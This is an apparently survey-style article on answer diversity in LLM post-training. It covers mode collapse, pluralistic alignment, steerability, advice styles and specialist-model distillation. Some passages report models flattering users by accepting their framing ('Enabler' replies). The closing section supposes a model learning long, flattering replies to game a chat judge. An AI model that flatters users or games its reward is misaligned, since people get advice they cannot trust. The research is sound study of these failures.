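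This method is called MoDA. In 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades before training and 40 after. On held-out prompts from Infinity-Chat, the average embedding distance between answers was 0.13 for the original model, 0.27 with DivPO and 0.48 with MoDA. The untrained model given the same role instructions had a much smaller distance than the trained model, so the roles alone don't explain the increase.

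However, embedding distance is close to what the training rewarded. A separate measure, which checks whether one answer implies another, rose only from 0.40 to 0.47, so the apparent size of the improvement again depends on how difference is judged.

The effect on quality varied by task and model. With reasoning switched off, MoDA's average on seven general tests rose from 62.9 to 73.2, mostly because of two multiple-choice tests. Its score on NoveltyBench, a set of creative, open-ended requests, rose from 4.58 to 5.47, while scores on two tests of scientific ideas fell slightly. With reasoning switched on, its answers became far more varied, but its NoveltyBench score dropped from 4.90 to 3.39. When the researchers removed the quality reward and threshold, variety was highest and accuracy fell sharply in the varied mode.

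An answer can also pass the threshold without being acceptable. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The six roles each named a different book: *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Great Gatsby*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger*, *The Midnight Library* and *The Night Fire*. But few lists of top books include *The Night Fire*, a crime novel by Michael Connelly, and four of the six titles contain "night".

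## Advice and contested questions: one answer, a range, or an answer fitted to the person

Someone who asks a model whether to lend their brother money usually asks once, so they benefit little from variety between replies. For variety to help them, the reply has to include several possible answers or adapt to what they say about themselves.

### Three ways to reflect a range of views

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers at once. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time.) A steerable model answers faithfully from whatever outlook the user or developer specifies. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani,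 2026), a survey of the field, adds that each aim needs its own kind of evidence.

| Aim | Reply to "Should I lend my brother money?" | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out the case for lending, for lending less on written terms, and for refusing | The reply covers the positions that people support |
| Steerable | Starts from the user's statement that family comes first and works out what follows | The reply is faithful to that outlook |
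| Distributional | Recommends lending in 60 per cent of replies if 60 per cent of the population would lend | The shares match a survey of that population |

The aims can conflict, because a model that always sets out every side of the loan question can't also recommend lending in 60 per cent of its replies. Meeting one aim also doesn't guarantee meeting another. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found that models could cover a range of views without matching how common those views were.

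### When each aim is the wrong one

Covering every position is a mistake when the question has an answer. The number 196 has nine divisors, and it would be absurd for a reply to present eight as another legitimate view. It is nearly as bad to tell someone who would miss the rent by lending money that some people would lend and others wouldn't. Sorensen and colleagues try to prevent this by separating correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A popular mistake could count as reasonable because many people agree with it, so they allow developers to add restrictions. They also suggest that a reply should state how much support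 each position has, to avoid false balance.

Fitting the answer to the person can turn into flattery. Suppose a user who is deciding whether to lend money to a brother writes, "Family comes first, and I know he'll pay me back this time." A steerable model should accept the user's view of how much family loyalty matters and reason from it. But whether the brother will repay is a prediction that doesn't depend on the user's outlook, and he has repaid only one of two earlier loans.

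*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks people's free-form answers into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's reply covers. Coverage fell systematically when the model had information about the user's beliefs. A narrower reply isn't always worse, since someone who has decided to lend money and wants help with the terms doesn't need arguments against lending. But a user's belief about a disputed matter is often a good reason to mention the other side. Steering replies towards a group's views also risks stereotyping. If a user mentions their religion, the model may answer with a stereotype of what followers of that religion think about family and money.

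A model that matches a population's answers also repeats its mistakes. If a fifth of people would borrow at a ruinous rate to help a brother, a model that matched them perfectly would recommend doing so in a fifth of its replies. Sorensen and colleagues consider this aim mainly useful for simulating populations and trying out surveys, where a researcher wants to know what people would say. They also point out that for many open-ended questions there is no data on how often people give each answer, and that nobody has settled whose answers a general chatbot should match.

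As with the pooled weather forecasts, a model can be accurate overall but wrong about particular groups. In an example adapted from Wu and Bodhwani, 80 per cent of one group would lend and 20 per cent of another group of the same size would. A model that swaps the two figures is off by 60 percentage points for each group, but still correctly predicts that half of all people would lend.

### Variety that moves inside the reply

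For advice, the measured drop in variety between replies may matter less than it seems. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that post-training gathers into one reply much of what a base model spreads over many. If someone asks whether to lend money, five replies from a base model might be to lend it, to refuse, to put the loan in writing, to talk to a sister first, and something irrelevant about mortgages. A post-trained model might give nearly the same reply every time, but that reply would include all four relevant suggestions.

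They compared Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 Chat 7B, its post-trained version, on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 broader ones, including requests for advice. On the controversial questions, the chat model's answers were about eleven times as long as the base model's. The overlap in vocabulary between two answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36, so by the usual measures the chat model's answers were less varied.

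The researchers compared each chat-model answer with five base-model answers to see what was missing. GPT-4 rated how much of each base answer the chat model had covered and, separately, how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with a lot of uncovered content tended to be unhelpful. GPT-4 also classified the answers to the controversial questions by stance. The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model mostly presented both sides.

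This is a good reason not to treat every drop in variety between replies as a loss. It also shows a weakness in measures such as embedding distance, which compare whole replies and don't measure the variety within each one. The argument doesn't apply to requests for metaphors, though, because users want only one per reply.

Even for advice, the evidence is limited because it comes from one small 2023 model and relies on GPT-4's ratings. The comparison was also with the base model's own output, so a view that both models left out would go undetected. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used people as the standard instead, testing eight models on 60 questions with 1,208 participants representative of the US population. On a scale where 1 means the replies represent every viewpoint, the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. A single reply may cover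 more viewpoints than a single base-model sample did and still leave out most of what people think.

### Losing the ability to argue the other side

A balanced reply also doesn't show whether the model could take one side if a user asked. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes a model's default, which is what it says when nobody specifies an outlook, from its steerability.

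The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflect opposite ends of a cultural scale. One scale runs from putting the group first to putting the individual first, and another from planning ahead to leaving things open. For each of six scales, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model to choose one end and another copy to choose the other. They then tested the models on questions kept out of training. A model passed the steering test on a question only if it could follow instructions to answer from either end. In the recognition test, it had to pick out which action matched a described outlook, again for both ends.

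| Llama 3.1, average of twelve runs | Before | After one-sided training | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

(The first figure is 50 per cent by construction, because the runs cover both ends of every scale.)

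The researchers kept all questions about family and work out of training, but the models still chose the trained side on 99 per cent of the family questions. So a model that learned to put the individual first from questions about schools and hobbies would probably also lean towards refusing the brother.

The near-total loss of steerability applies to multiple-choice questions. When the models answered in their own words, an LLM judge rated how well they followed instructions on a seven-point scale, where four is neutral. Their average rating when told to argue the untrained side fell only from 6.28 to 5.12. Some models that always picked the trained option could still argue for the other in prose, so a chatbot user would notice less damage than the table suggests.

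Preference data with some disagreement could still produce a strong default. With RLHF at its strongest setting, the default reached 93 per cent when a quarter of the labels favoured the other side, about the same as with unanimous labels. It reached 70 per cent when the labels were split 55 to 45.

These results are compatible with those of Lake and colleagues. Dierking and colleagues deliberately rewarded one side of each question, whereas Llama 2 Chat's training seems to have favoured replies that present both sides. Dierking and colleagues say their set-up isn't meant to describe released models, whose training mixes many goals. What a model loses depends on what its training rewards. A developer who checks only the default reply won't see a loss of steerability.

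The last column of the table is encouraging because the repair took little training and left the default mostly unchanged. The training included only questions about which answer matches which outlook, with no instructions to take a side. However, those questions are worded similarly to such instructions, which may explain some of the recovery.

#### Setting the mix of views in advance

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way for developers to choose how often each view appears by default. In their analysis, the best trade-off between reward and a target mix gives each view a share proportional to

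(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − w) × (target share)^w

where w runs from zero, which ignores the target, to one, which matches it exactly. Suppose RLHF has turned a modest majority among raters into a model that recommends lending 98 per cent of the time, and the target is an even split. With w at one half, the model recommends lending 87.5 per cent of the time. The relative probabilities of the replies within each view don't change, so the model still favours the best-scoring arguments for refusing when it recommends a refusal.

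In practice, their training method sets one target for the mix of views across all requests that involve the same values. The researchers prefer this because a model doesn't need to change its answer each time someone repeats a question. But a model could then meet a target of an even split by favouring loyalty for everyone who asks about a loan and independence for everyone who asks about, say, moving back in with their parents. The researchers have tried the method in only two settings, where it moved the mix of views closer to the target, but the model also learned to favour one side of a different scale.

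### Advice that always reassures

Advice also varies in approach. Someone considering a third loan to an unreliable brother may need comfort, a challenge or a template for a written agreement. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies into five types. A Healer comforts and a Stoic challenges, and both help people see their situation clearly and decide for themselves. A Technician gives neutral, practical help. An Enabler is a failed Healer who comforts people by going along with whatever they claim, and a Doomer is a failed Stoic who criticises without offering a way forward.

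The researchers collected 1,280 advice requests from Reddit and compared the replies that Reddit users had rated highly with those of three leading models of late 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. An LLM judge classed 46 per cent of the human replies as Healer, and 91 to 99.8 per cent of the models' replies. The effective number of types, measured by entropy, was 3.87 for people and 1.01 to 1.45 for the models. Using other judges changed the size of this gap but not its direction.

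The same pattern appears during the post-training of Olmo 3. On a larger set of requests, Healer replies made up 27 per cent of the base model's output, 70 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, 78 per cent after DPO and 74 per cent in the final Instruct model. A Healer reply could list every option for the loan and still reassure someone who needed to be asked bluntly about the last two.

#### Imitating people restores the variety but not the quality

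Fine-tuning Olmo 3 Instruct on the human replies made its advice as varied as the humans' but also worse. When the human reply was Stoic, 57 to 68 per cent of the fine-tuned models' replies were Doomer. In a blind test, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked the fine-tuned models above the original only about a quarter of the time. Their rankings were similar whether they were judging what the person would want to hear now or what would help in the longer term.

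The best of the researchers' 13 training recipes kept the approach of human replies but not their wording. The model wrote several replies to each request, some of them with guidance drawn from the human reply. The researchers fine-tuned it on the reply whose approach was closest to the human one, then used reinforcement learning to raise a quality score from an LLM judge. The model's tendency to accept the user's framing of the situation fell from 4.68 to 3.92 on a five-point scale.

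A second group of 159 raters compared this model with the original. They ranked the new model higher 49.5 per cent of the time for what the person would want now, and 56.3 per cent for longer-term help. Ordinary preference data records only which reply a rater likes on reading it, so it could easily have failed to show this improvement. The raters also thought the new model's advice slightly more likely to cause harm, although the LLM judges had predicted less harm. Nobody followed up with the people who had asked for advice, so the study can't show which replies would have helped them.

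The human standard is debatable too. Reddit users sometimes reward replies for being entertaining or cruel, and an even spread over the five types would be a poor goal because two of them are failures. The important finding is that the models rarely challenge anyone constructively. Where the human reply called for a challenge, Olmo 3 Instruct gave a constructive one about 5 per cent of the time. A simple classifier given the model's internal activity from just before it replied identified 75 per cent of these cases. The information was therefore available, but much of it may have come from the wording of the requests, since a classifier given only the input embeddings did almost as well overall.

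### Describing a split that a model can't sample

Post-training also makes the distributional aim harder to reach. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models' answers to international survey questions with those of real respondents, before and after post-training. For Llama 2 13B, the distance from US respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where zero is a perfect match.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that GPT-4o, when told to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, answered A in all 200 attempts. When asked to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70 and 30. The paper measures the gap between the requested and actual proportions as the share of the probability that would have to move for the two to match. In Olmo 2, this gap grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 after RLVR.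 Extra training on programming text, without instructions, didn't widen the gap in a Qwen model, so further training alone doesn't explain the increase. The base models also sampled inaccurately, though less so than the post-trained ones.

The researchers then took 100 questions from American opinion surveys. The usual way to simulate a survey is to describe a different character in each prompt and count the answers. With 100 characters, the totals were 0.46 away from the real survey results. Asking the model once to estimate the whole distribution cut the error to 0.22. In a smaller test, the researchers put 20 of the questions to each of five characters 50 times, and 57 per cent of the pairs of question and character produced the same answer every time.

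A researcher who wants to estimate public opinion therefore does better to ask a model for the percentages. Knowing that people disagree could also help someone asking for advice. Even if a model always recommends lending to relatives, its reply can include the fact that people are divided about it, which is more useful to a single reader than a reply drawn at random.

A percentage such as "about 62 per cent of people would lend" may be wrong even if it is precise and the model gives it consistently. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models to estimate where travellers would fly, with probabilities for 300 American airports. Each model's top choices stabilised after a few repetitions, but the models disagreed widely with one another. Even among Llama models of different sizes, the five most likely destinations were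 the same in fewer than 13 per cent of cases. The study didn't check the estimates against real travellers, but estimates that differ this much can't all be right.

### Confident advice where advisers disagree

A reply can be falsely precise even if it contains no numbers. Suppose a user asks whether to lend money to their brother. If the model knows nothing about the brother, "Don't lend him the money" is more definite than the facts allow. Even when the facts are clear, that answer can be too definite if the decision depends on how much the user values loyalty.

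Sorensen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that models often gave advice confidently but inconsistently, and that this influenced users' own judgements. Preference training may encourage this confidence, because people tend to favour assertive answers.

Such overconfidence is hard to measure. Researchers usually check a model's calibration by comparing its confidence with its accuracy, but when several answers are acceptable, there is no single correct answer to measure accuracy against. Another common method is to ask the same question repeatedly and treat agreement among the replies as a sign of confidence. Mode collapse makes this method unreliable, because a model that recommends lending 50 times out of 50 may do so only because training has narrowed the range of its answers. A more suitable test would give the same detailed case to the model and to experienced advisers, then compare the firmness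 of the model's recommendation with the level of agreement among the advisers.

A good adviser would firmly oppose lending the rent money and would ask for any missing facts that might settle whether to make the loan. The adviser would need to set out more than one view only on the choice between loyalty and independence, and may not need to do so if the user has already said which matters more.

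Developers' published rules include similar requirements. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, told models to describe the significant views on a contested topic fairly and to avoid false balance by giving each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. It also told them not to change their position just to agree with a user. Dierking and colleagues point out that a perfectly steerable model could follow any such specification once it had worked out which rule applied. Following the rule about proportion takes more than steerability, because the model also needs information about how common each view is, and nobody has surveyed this for most questions about brothers and money.

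## Whether one training pipeline can serve both kinds of task

Companies already release single models that can count divisors and write metaphors. Whether one pipeline trained them depends on what the two tasks have to share:

| What the tasks share | What that means |
|---|---|
| The released model | The same weights answer both requests |
| The optimisation run | The same series of updates trains the model on both |
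| The form of reward | The same kind of check or judge scores both |
| The goal for variety | The same rule decides how much the answers should vary |

The two kinds of task can share a released model, a training run or a form of reward without sharing all three. A company can train a mathematics model and a writing model separately and then merge them into one released model. It can also train one model on both tasks in a single run, with a program scoring its counts of a number's divisors and a judge scoring its metaphors. A rubric can score either task, but the tasks still need different amounts of variety, because only the divisor count should be the same every time.

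A rule that gives every acceptable mode an equal share of the answers, which is roughly what MARA aims for, could handle some tasks of both kinds. A model that followed it would always say nine when that is the only acceptable answer, and would vary its metaphors widely. Someone would still have to decide, for each task, which answers are acceptable and which count as different. The rule also fails for the loan question, because the model would recommend lending to a random share of users.

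### From mixing to merging at DeepSeek

DeepSeek has tried both mixed and separate training. Lambert recounts that the last stage of training its R1 model combined checks by programs with reward models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a more elaborate process. The developers first trained specialist models in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and several kinds of agent work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Writing and general questions were separate domains. The specialists then generated training examples for the final model, which was slightly weaker than the specialists until reinforcement learning eliminated the difference.

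V3.2's final reinforcement learning run combined reasoning, agent tasks and general requests. The developers say this balances the domains and avoids the forgetting that can occur when a model trains on them one after another. The run still used two main forms of reward. Rules checked the outcome of reasoning and agent tasks, while a language model scored responses to general requests against a rubric for each prompt.

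The developers also found that the best strength of KL penalty varies by domain, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. Like Dr. GRPO, their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards, and leaving out that step suits judged tasks such as the metaphor.

Some of V3.2's agent tasks have many acceptable answers that a program can check. In one, a user asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that doesn't repeat a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. The program can check whether an itinerary follows these rules, but not whether the user would enjoy the trip.

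For V4, DeepSeek dropped the mixed stage. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes more than ten specialists, each fine-tuned and then trained with GRPO on its own domain's prompts and rewards. On-policy distillation then combines them into one model. DeepSeek says this largely avoids the performance loss that mixed training and direct weight merging often cause, but its description of the method includes no side-by-side test.

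DeepSeek also dropped the usual reward model for V4. For tasks that are hard to check, the model being trained judges the answers itself using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its writing. DeepSeek says this design produces robust scores and reduces the need for human annotation.

The writer and the judge may make the same mistakes. A model that undervalues the metaphor about the steep stairs will rarely write one like it, and will mark it down when it does. Adding judges helps only if their mistakes differ. Suppose three judges each pass a dull metaphor 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will pass it about 10 per cent of the time, but if all three make the same errors, a majority will still pass it 20 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's human annotations provide an outside check, though the company says it needs very few of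 them.

V4 does well in DeepSeek's own writing tests. On everyday Chinese writing, V4 Pro beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 62.7 per cent of comparisons and lost in 34.1 per cent. In creative writing, it won 77.5 per cent of the comparisons on quality. On the hardest prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 beat it by 52.0 to 45.9 per cent. These tests compare single answers, so they don't measure variety.

In answering questions with web search, V4 Pro beat V3.2 by a wide margin overall. V3.2 was still fairly competitive on comparisons and recommendations, which DeepSeek says call for balanced reasoning from several perspectives. The new pipeline may have helped least on questions without a single correct answer, but the two models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

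### Why Motif and Upstage train specialists separately

The South Korean company Motif Technologies had ways of scoring answers in 13 domains but chose not to train one model on all of them at once (*Motif 3*, 2026). Its developers explain that scoring takes much longer in some domains than in others, and that the rewards vary by different amounts. They add that mixing unrelated rewards links failures that would otherwise stay separate.

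The difference in time is easy to picture. A program can check a divisor count in a moment, whereas a single attempt at an office task, in which the model writes spreadsheets, slides and reports, can take 45 minutes. The rewards differ just as much:

| Task | How Motif scores an answer | Possible rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Work in a computer terminal | A program checks the outcome | 0 or 1 |
| Office documents | An LLM judge compares the document with a reference, in both orders | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
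| Hard questions that the model may decline | An LLM judge gives one of four grades | 0, 0.333, 0.666 or 1 |
| Chat in Korean | An LLM judge looks for faults, then a rule adjusts for length | 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 |

On the hard questions, the model gets a reward of 0.333 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. This makes sense when the model might invent a fact, but it would be odd when the task is to write a metaphor, because there is no fact to get wrong.

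The chat reward would suit other tasks even less. A Korean reply must first avoid eight faults, such as repetition, needless English and impolite phrasing. It then scores 0.5 if it is shorter than 256 tokens, 1.0 from 256 up to 512, 1.5 from 512 up to 1,024, and 1.0 beyond that. A perfect one-sentence metaphor would therefore score a third as much as a faultless reply of 700 tokens. Training a separate chat specialist keeps this rule out of the other domains during reinforcement learning, although merging the specialists can still pass on habits the rule creates.

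Motif trained six specialists with reinforcement learning and a seventh, for software engineering, with supervised fine-tuning. Upstage, another South Korean company, used both mixed and separate training. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixed run on checkable tasks, mostly in science and mathematics, followed by twelve specialists. Three cover reasoning, five cover agents and tools, and four cover instruction following, human preference, safety and knowing when not to answer. Upstage says it trained its specialists with verifiable rewards, but doesn't explain how a program would verify human preference.

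### On-policy distillation step by step

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In off-policy distillation, the student learns from answers that the teacher wrote, as V3.2 did from its specialists' examples. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by an AI company, compares this with watching a chess grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions that a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is more like having a teacher grade each of your own moves. It works in five steps:

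1. The student receives a request and writes an answer.
2. The software passes the request and the answer to the specialist for that kind of task.
3. The specialist reads the answer and, at each position, gives its own probabilities for the next token. It doesn't write an answer of its own.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.
5. The student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

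In RLVR, a program gives one reward for a whole answer, whereas here the student gets a signal at every token. If the student factors 196 correctly but then adds instead of multiplying, the strongest correction should fall near the mistake.

In the last stage, Motif and Upstage stop using the specialists' original rewards. Upstage's developers argue that a specialist's probabilities already reflect the rewards it trained on. They accept that the student will probably match its teachers but not surpass them. This stage therefore treats mathematics and chat the same way, in one run with one loss, although the earlier training took many runs and used several kinds of reward.

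#### Can distillation narrow the answers?

The usual loss is reverse KL, which is also used in the KL penalty, but here the teacher replaces the reference model. Upstage's developers welcome its tendency to concentrate the student on whatever the teacher is confident about. Jin, Min and colleagues, in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, show that this tendency reduces the variety of the student's answers. They also find that the training signal becomes unstable where the teacher spreads its probability over many possible next words, as a good teacher should after "Time is a".

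In theory, reverse KL needn't narrow anything, because the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The problem arises before the student gets there. For a single choice of word, each update pushes a word's score by an amount proportional to

student(word) × (ln(teacher(word) / student(word)) + KL)

The formula multiplies everything by the student's own probability, so a word that the student hardly ever uses gets only a small push, even if the teacher uses it often. With forward KL, the push is teacher(word) − student(word). Here is an invented example:

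| Next word after "Time is a" | River | Landlord | Thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Teacher's probability | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Push under reverse KL | −0.17 | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Push under forward KL | −0.30 | +0.11 | +0.19 |

The student underuses "thief" more than any other word, yet reverse KL pushes it only about a quarter as hard as it pushes "landlord". Forward KL pushes "thief" up more than any other word. To fix this, Jin and colleagues propose adding forward KL to the loss.

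DeepSeek and Upstage calculate the loss over the whole vocabulary. Motif's developers calculate it from only the token the student drew, which gives the same gradient on average but with more noise. In the example, the student draws "thief" only once in a hundred draws.

Combining several teachers on the same request could narrow the answers further. DeepSeek's formula adds up the reverse KL to every teacher, each with a weight. If the weights add up to one, the student that minimises this sum gives each answer a probability proportional to

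teacher₁(answer)^w₁ × teacher₂(answer)^w₂ × …

Suppose two equally weighted teachers both choose the river 60 per cent of the time. One chooses the landlord 39 per cent of the time and the thief 1 per cent, and the other does the reverse. Averaging their probabilities would give 60, 20 and 20 per cent, but the formula gives about 83, 9 and 9, so the metaphor that both teachers overuse becomes more common. Motif and Upstage avoid this by sending each request to only one teacher. DeepSeek probably does much the same, since its software sorts the training samples by teacher.

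Upstage reports that entropy shrank during distillation without collapsing. Some shrinkage is welcome for the divisor count, but one overall statement about entropy isn't enough to tell how much of the shrinkage came from requests like the metaphor. Even a student that copies its teacher perfectly will copy its lack of variety. If the writing specialist nearly always chooses the river, the merged model will too, so developers who want varied metaphors have to start with the specialist's training.

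### Mixing and merging compared

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares the two approaches. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 14 million examples. They then trained five specialists from it for 400 steps each and merged them by on-policy distillation. Separately, they trained one model on all five domains for 1,000 steps.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Specialist in that domain | Merged model | Mixed run |
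|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 56.0 | 77.7 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.3 | 63.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 53.6 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| BFCL v3 (using tools) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 60.7 |
| Average of all nine tests | 48.0 | 60.2 | 61.6 | 61.2 |

On average, both combined models did slightly better than the matching specialists, so combining the domains helped more than it hurt. The mixed run used 10,051 hours of GPU time, 58.3 per cent of the total needed to train the specialists and merge them. Part of that saving comes from training for fewer steps. When the researchers gave each specialist only 200 steps, which made the budgets similar, the mixed run scored 4.15 points higher on average.

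The researchers report that mixing severely weakened the model's ability to verify the steps of its own reasoning, a decline that doesn't appear in the scores.

None of the five domains is open-ended. Instruction following comes closest, because its prompts come from real conversations, but a program checks whether the model obeyed instructions added to them. Chat made up 31 per cent of the fine-tuning examples, but the reinforcement learning used no judge of quality, and none of the tests covered writing or variety. The results are good evidence that training on different domains need not cause interference, but they don't test Motif's worry about combining very different kinds of reward in one run.

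Researchers can also merge specialist models without further training. In *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) combined a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist from the Olmo 3 family. They ran each specialist on its own answers, recorded the inputs to each layer, then solved for the weights that best reproduced both specialists' outputs. The merged model averaged 61.1 on seven tests, compared with 59.8 for the mathematics specialist and 53.6 for the programming specialist.

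Their analysis suggests that a merged layer can reproduce both specialists exactly if the specialists' inputs to that layer point in entirely separate directions, but can only average their changes if the inputs have the same statistics. A request for a divisor count and a request for a metaphor might be represented differently enough inside a model for the two specialists to merge well, but Yang and colleagues tested only mathematics and programming.

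### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

If training a model on "crisp" tasks, which a program can check, also improved its performance on "fuzzy" tasks, which call for judgement, developers could improve its metaphors by training it on mathematics.

Skills carry over between checkable tasks. In *To Mix or To Merge*, mathematics training raised the GPQA-Diamond score from 42.7 to 58.5, more than science training did. Training on instructions raised the AIME 2024 score from 56.0 to 67.8. Yang and colleagues' programming specialist solved 85.6 per cent of MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 63.4 per cent for its base model. Some of that gain may come simply from learning to finish an answer and present it in the expected form.

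The benefit was much smaller for following instructions. On IFEval, the mathematics specialist scored 80.6, up from 79.5 before training, and the programming and science specialists scored slightly lower than before.

The limited evidence on writing suggests little benefit. The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models kept most of the base model's variety, but their stories were no better than the base model's. The model trained on the spy game with only mathematics became slightly worse at creative writing.

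These models were small, and their training was short by commercial standards. A company that spends most of a much longer run on mathematics and programming might see a larger decline in writing, if only because writing gets less of the training. The RLVRR experiment comes closest to testing mixed training directly. In it, an even mixture of mathematics and open-ended requests scored within half a point of training on either alone.

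Training on tasks with one correct answer may improve a model's advice more than its metaphors, because parts of advice can be checked. A model that has learned to check its arithmetic should be better at working out whether someone can afford to lend money to a brother, but that skill won't help it decide how much loyalty to the brother should count.

### Sorting requests by type

A single model can also aim for different kinds of variety if it first identifies the type of request. Jain and colleagues tested this without any training. The model assigns each request to one of their eight categories, then follows an instruction written for that category. For the divisor count, the instruction is to give different ways of reaching the one correct answer, and for the metaphor, it is to vary elements such as tone, genre and theme.

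The test used 344 prompts and five models, with five answers collected for each prompt. When asked generally for "different" responses, the models gave an average of two different answers to questions with only one correct answer. With an instruction written for that category, the three commercial models gave only one. On mathematics problems, the general request produced no real variety of method, while the specific instruction produced two or three strategies. The wording made no significant difference when the task was to name a country or roll a die. In categories where answers are harder to check, the specific instructions produced more variety in all five models.

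One prompt asked for a metaphor involving time, and at their default settings the models mostly wrote about rivers. The researchers plotted the answers on a two-dimensional map. The specific instruction enlarged the area the answers covered by a factor of 1.7 for GPT-4o, 1.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 for Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are only a rough guide, because one unusual answer can enlarge the area considerably.

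LLM judges using a checklist for each prompt rated the quality of the more varied answers only slightly lower, whereas a reward model scored them noticeably lower. Jain and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward model applying one standard to every task. But the checklist scores run only from one to five, so they could also miss a small decline.

#### When the model picks the wrong category

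The two small open models, which misclassified about half of the prompts, also lost more quality than the commercial ones when they varied their answers. Jain and colleagues partly attribute this to the misclassification. Even two of the researchers disagreed on 11 of the 200 prompts they classified independently, and another six didn't fit the classification scheme.

Treating a question with one correct answer as if it had several does much more harm than the reverse. If a model makes this mistake with the divisor count, its instruction is to give a different answer each time, and at most one of five can be right. In the worst case, misclassifying a tenth of such questions would lower a perfect model's accuracy from 100 to 92 per cent. If the model treats the metaphor as having one correct answer, it will write five versions of the same metaphor, and a user who sees only one won't notice.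 A cautious system would therefore vary its answers only when it was fairly sure that several were acceptable. Jain and colleagues suggest that a model could fall back on its ordinary behaviour when a request doesn't fit.

Many requests belong in more than one category. The researchers matched their scheme to published lists of what people use chatbots for, and found that practical guidance, for example, could be either problem-solving or advice. Suppose someone asks, "My brother wants to borrow 5,000 dollars for two years at 4 per cent interest. What would he pay each month, and should I do it?" A program can check the monthly payment, which is 217.12 dollars, but the second question asks for advice. If the whole request is treated as a problem with one solution, the model may give one recommendation as though it followed from the arithmetic. An instruction to vary the viewpoint, which suits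 advice, doesn't ensure that the payment is correct.

Distillation with one teacher per request has a similar difficulty. Developers usually know which domain a training prompt came from, so they will rarely send a simple divisor-counting problem to the chat specialist. But they have to send the question about the $5,000 to either a teacher good at sums or one good at advice.

Developers can also build the sorting into training. DARLING, a reinforcement learning method, rewards both quality and variety. In preliminary experiments, Jain and colleagues replaced its general measure of variety with LLM judges that applied a separate standard of variety to each category of task. The trained models gave more meaningfully different answers than models trained with GRPO or the original DARLING, and the method could also discourage variety where one answer was correct. One training run can therefore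 include both kinds of task, as long as the judge uses the right category for each request.

### Sharing a run or keeping runs apart

The case for a shared run is strongest for requests like the one about the 5,000 dollars. A developer could have a program check the monthly payment and a judge score the advice, with credit for the advice only if the payment is right. The model would then practise combining the two skills in one reply. Separate specialists might never train on such a request with both kinds of feedback. A shared run can also be cheaper, and developers can still set the reward, the KL penalty and the goal for variety separately for each prompt. The comparison of mixing and merging found little interference to offset these advantages, at least among checkable tasks.

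The case for separate runs is that judges are unreliable. In the medical experiments with rubrics, the appropriateness of the answers fell by about 20 points within 50 training steps, while V3.2's mixed run lasted for thousands. A developer who trains a separate specialist can stop at the right moment. Motif's developers, for instance, regularly tested their office-work specialist on tasks it hadn't trained on, and used the results to choose which version to keep. In a shared run, going back to an earlier version also discards what the model has since learned about mathematics. The developer could instead remove the judged requests and continue training, but the model's answers to such requests might keep changing, because all the tasks share the same weights.

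When both kinds of task share a training run, bad habits can also spread from one to the other. A model that learns to earn high scores from a chat judge with long, flattering replies may start to pad its mathematics answers too. The program that checks for the correct answer, nine, ignores the text around it, so the mathematics reward would not correct the padding.

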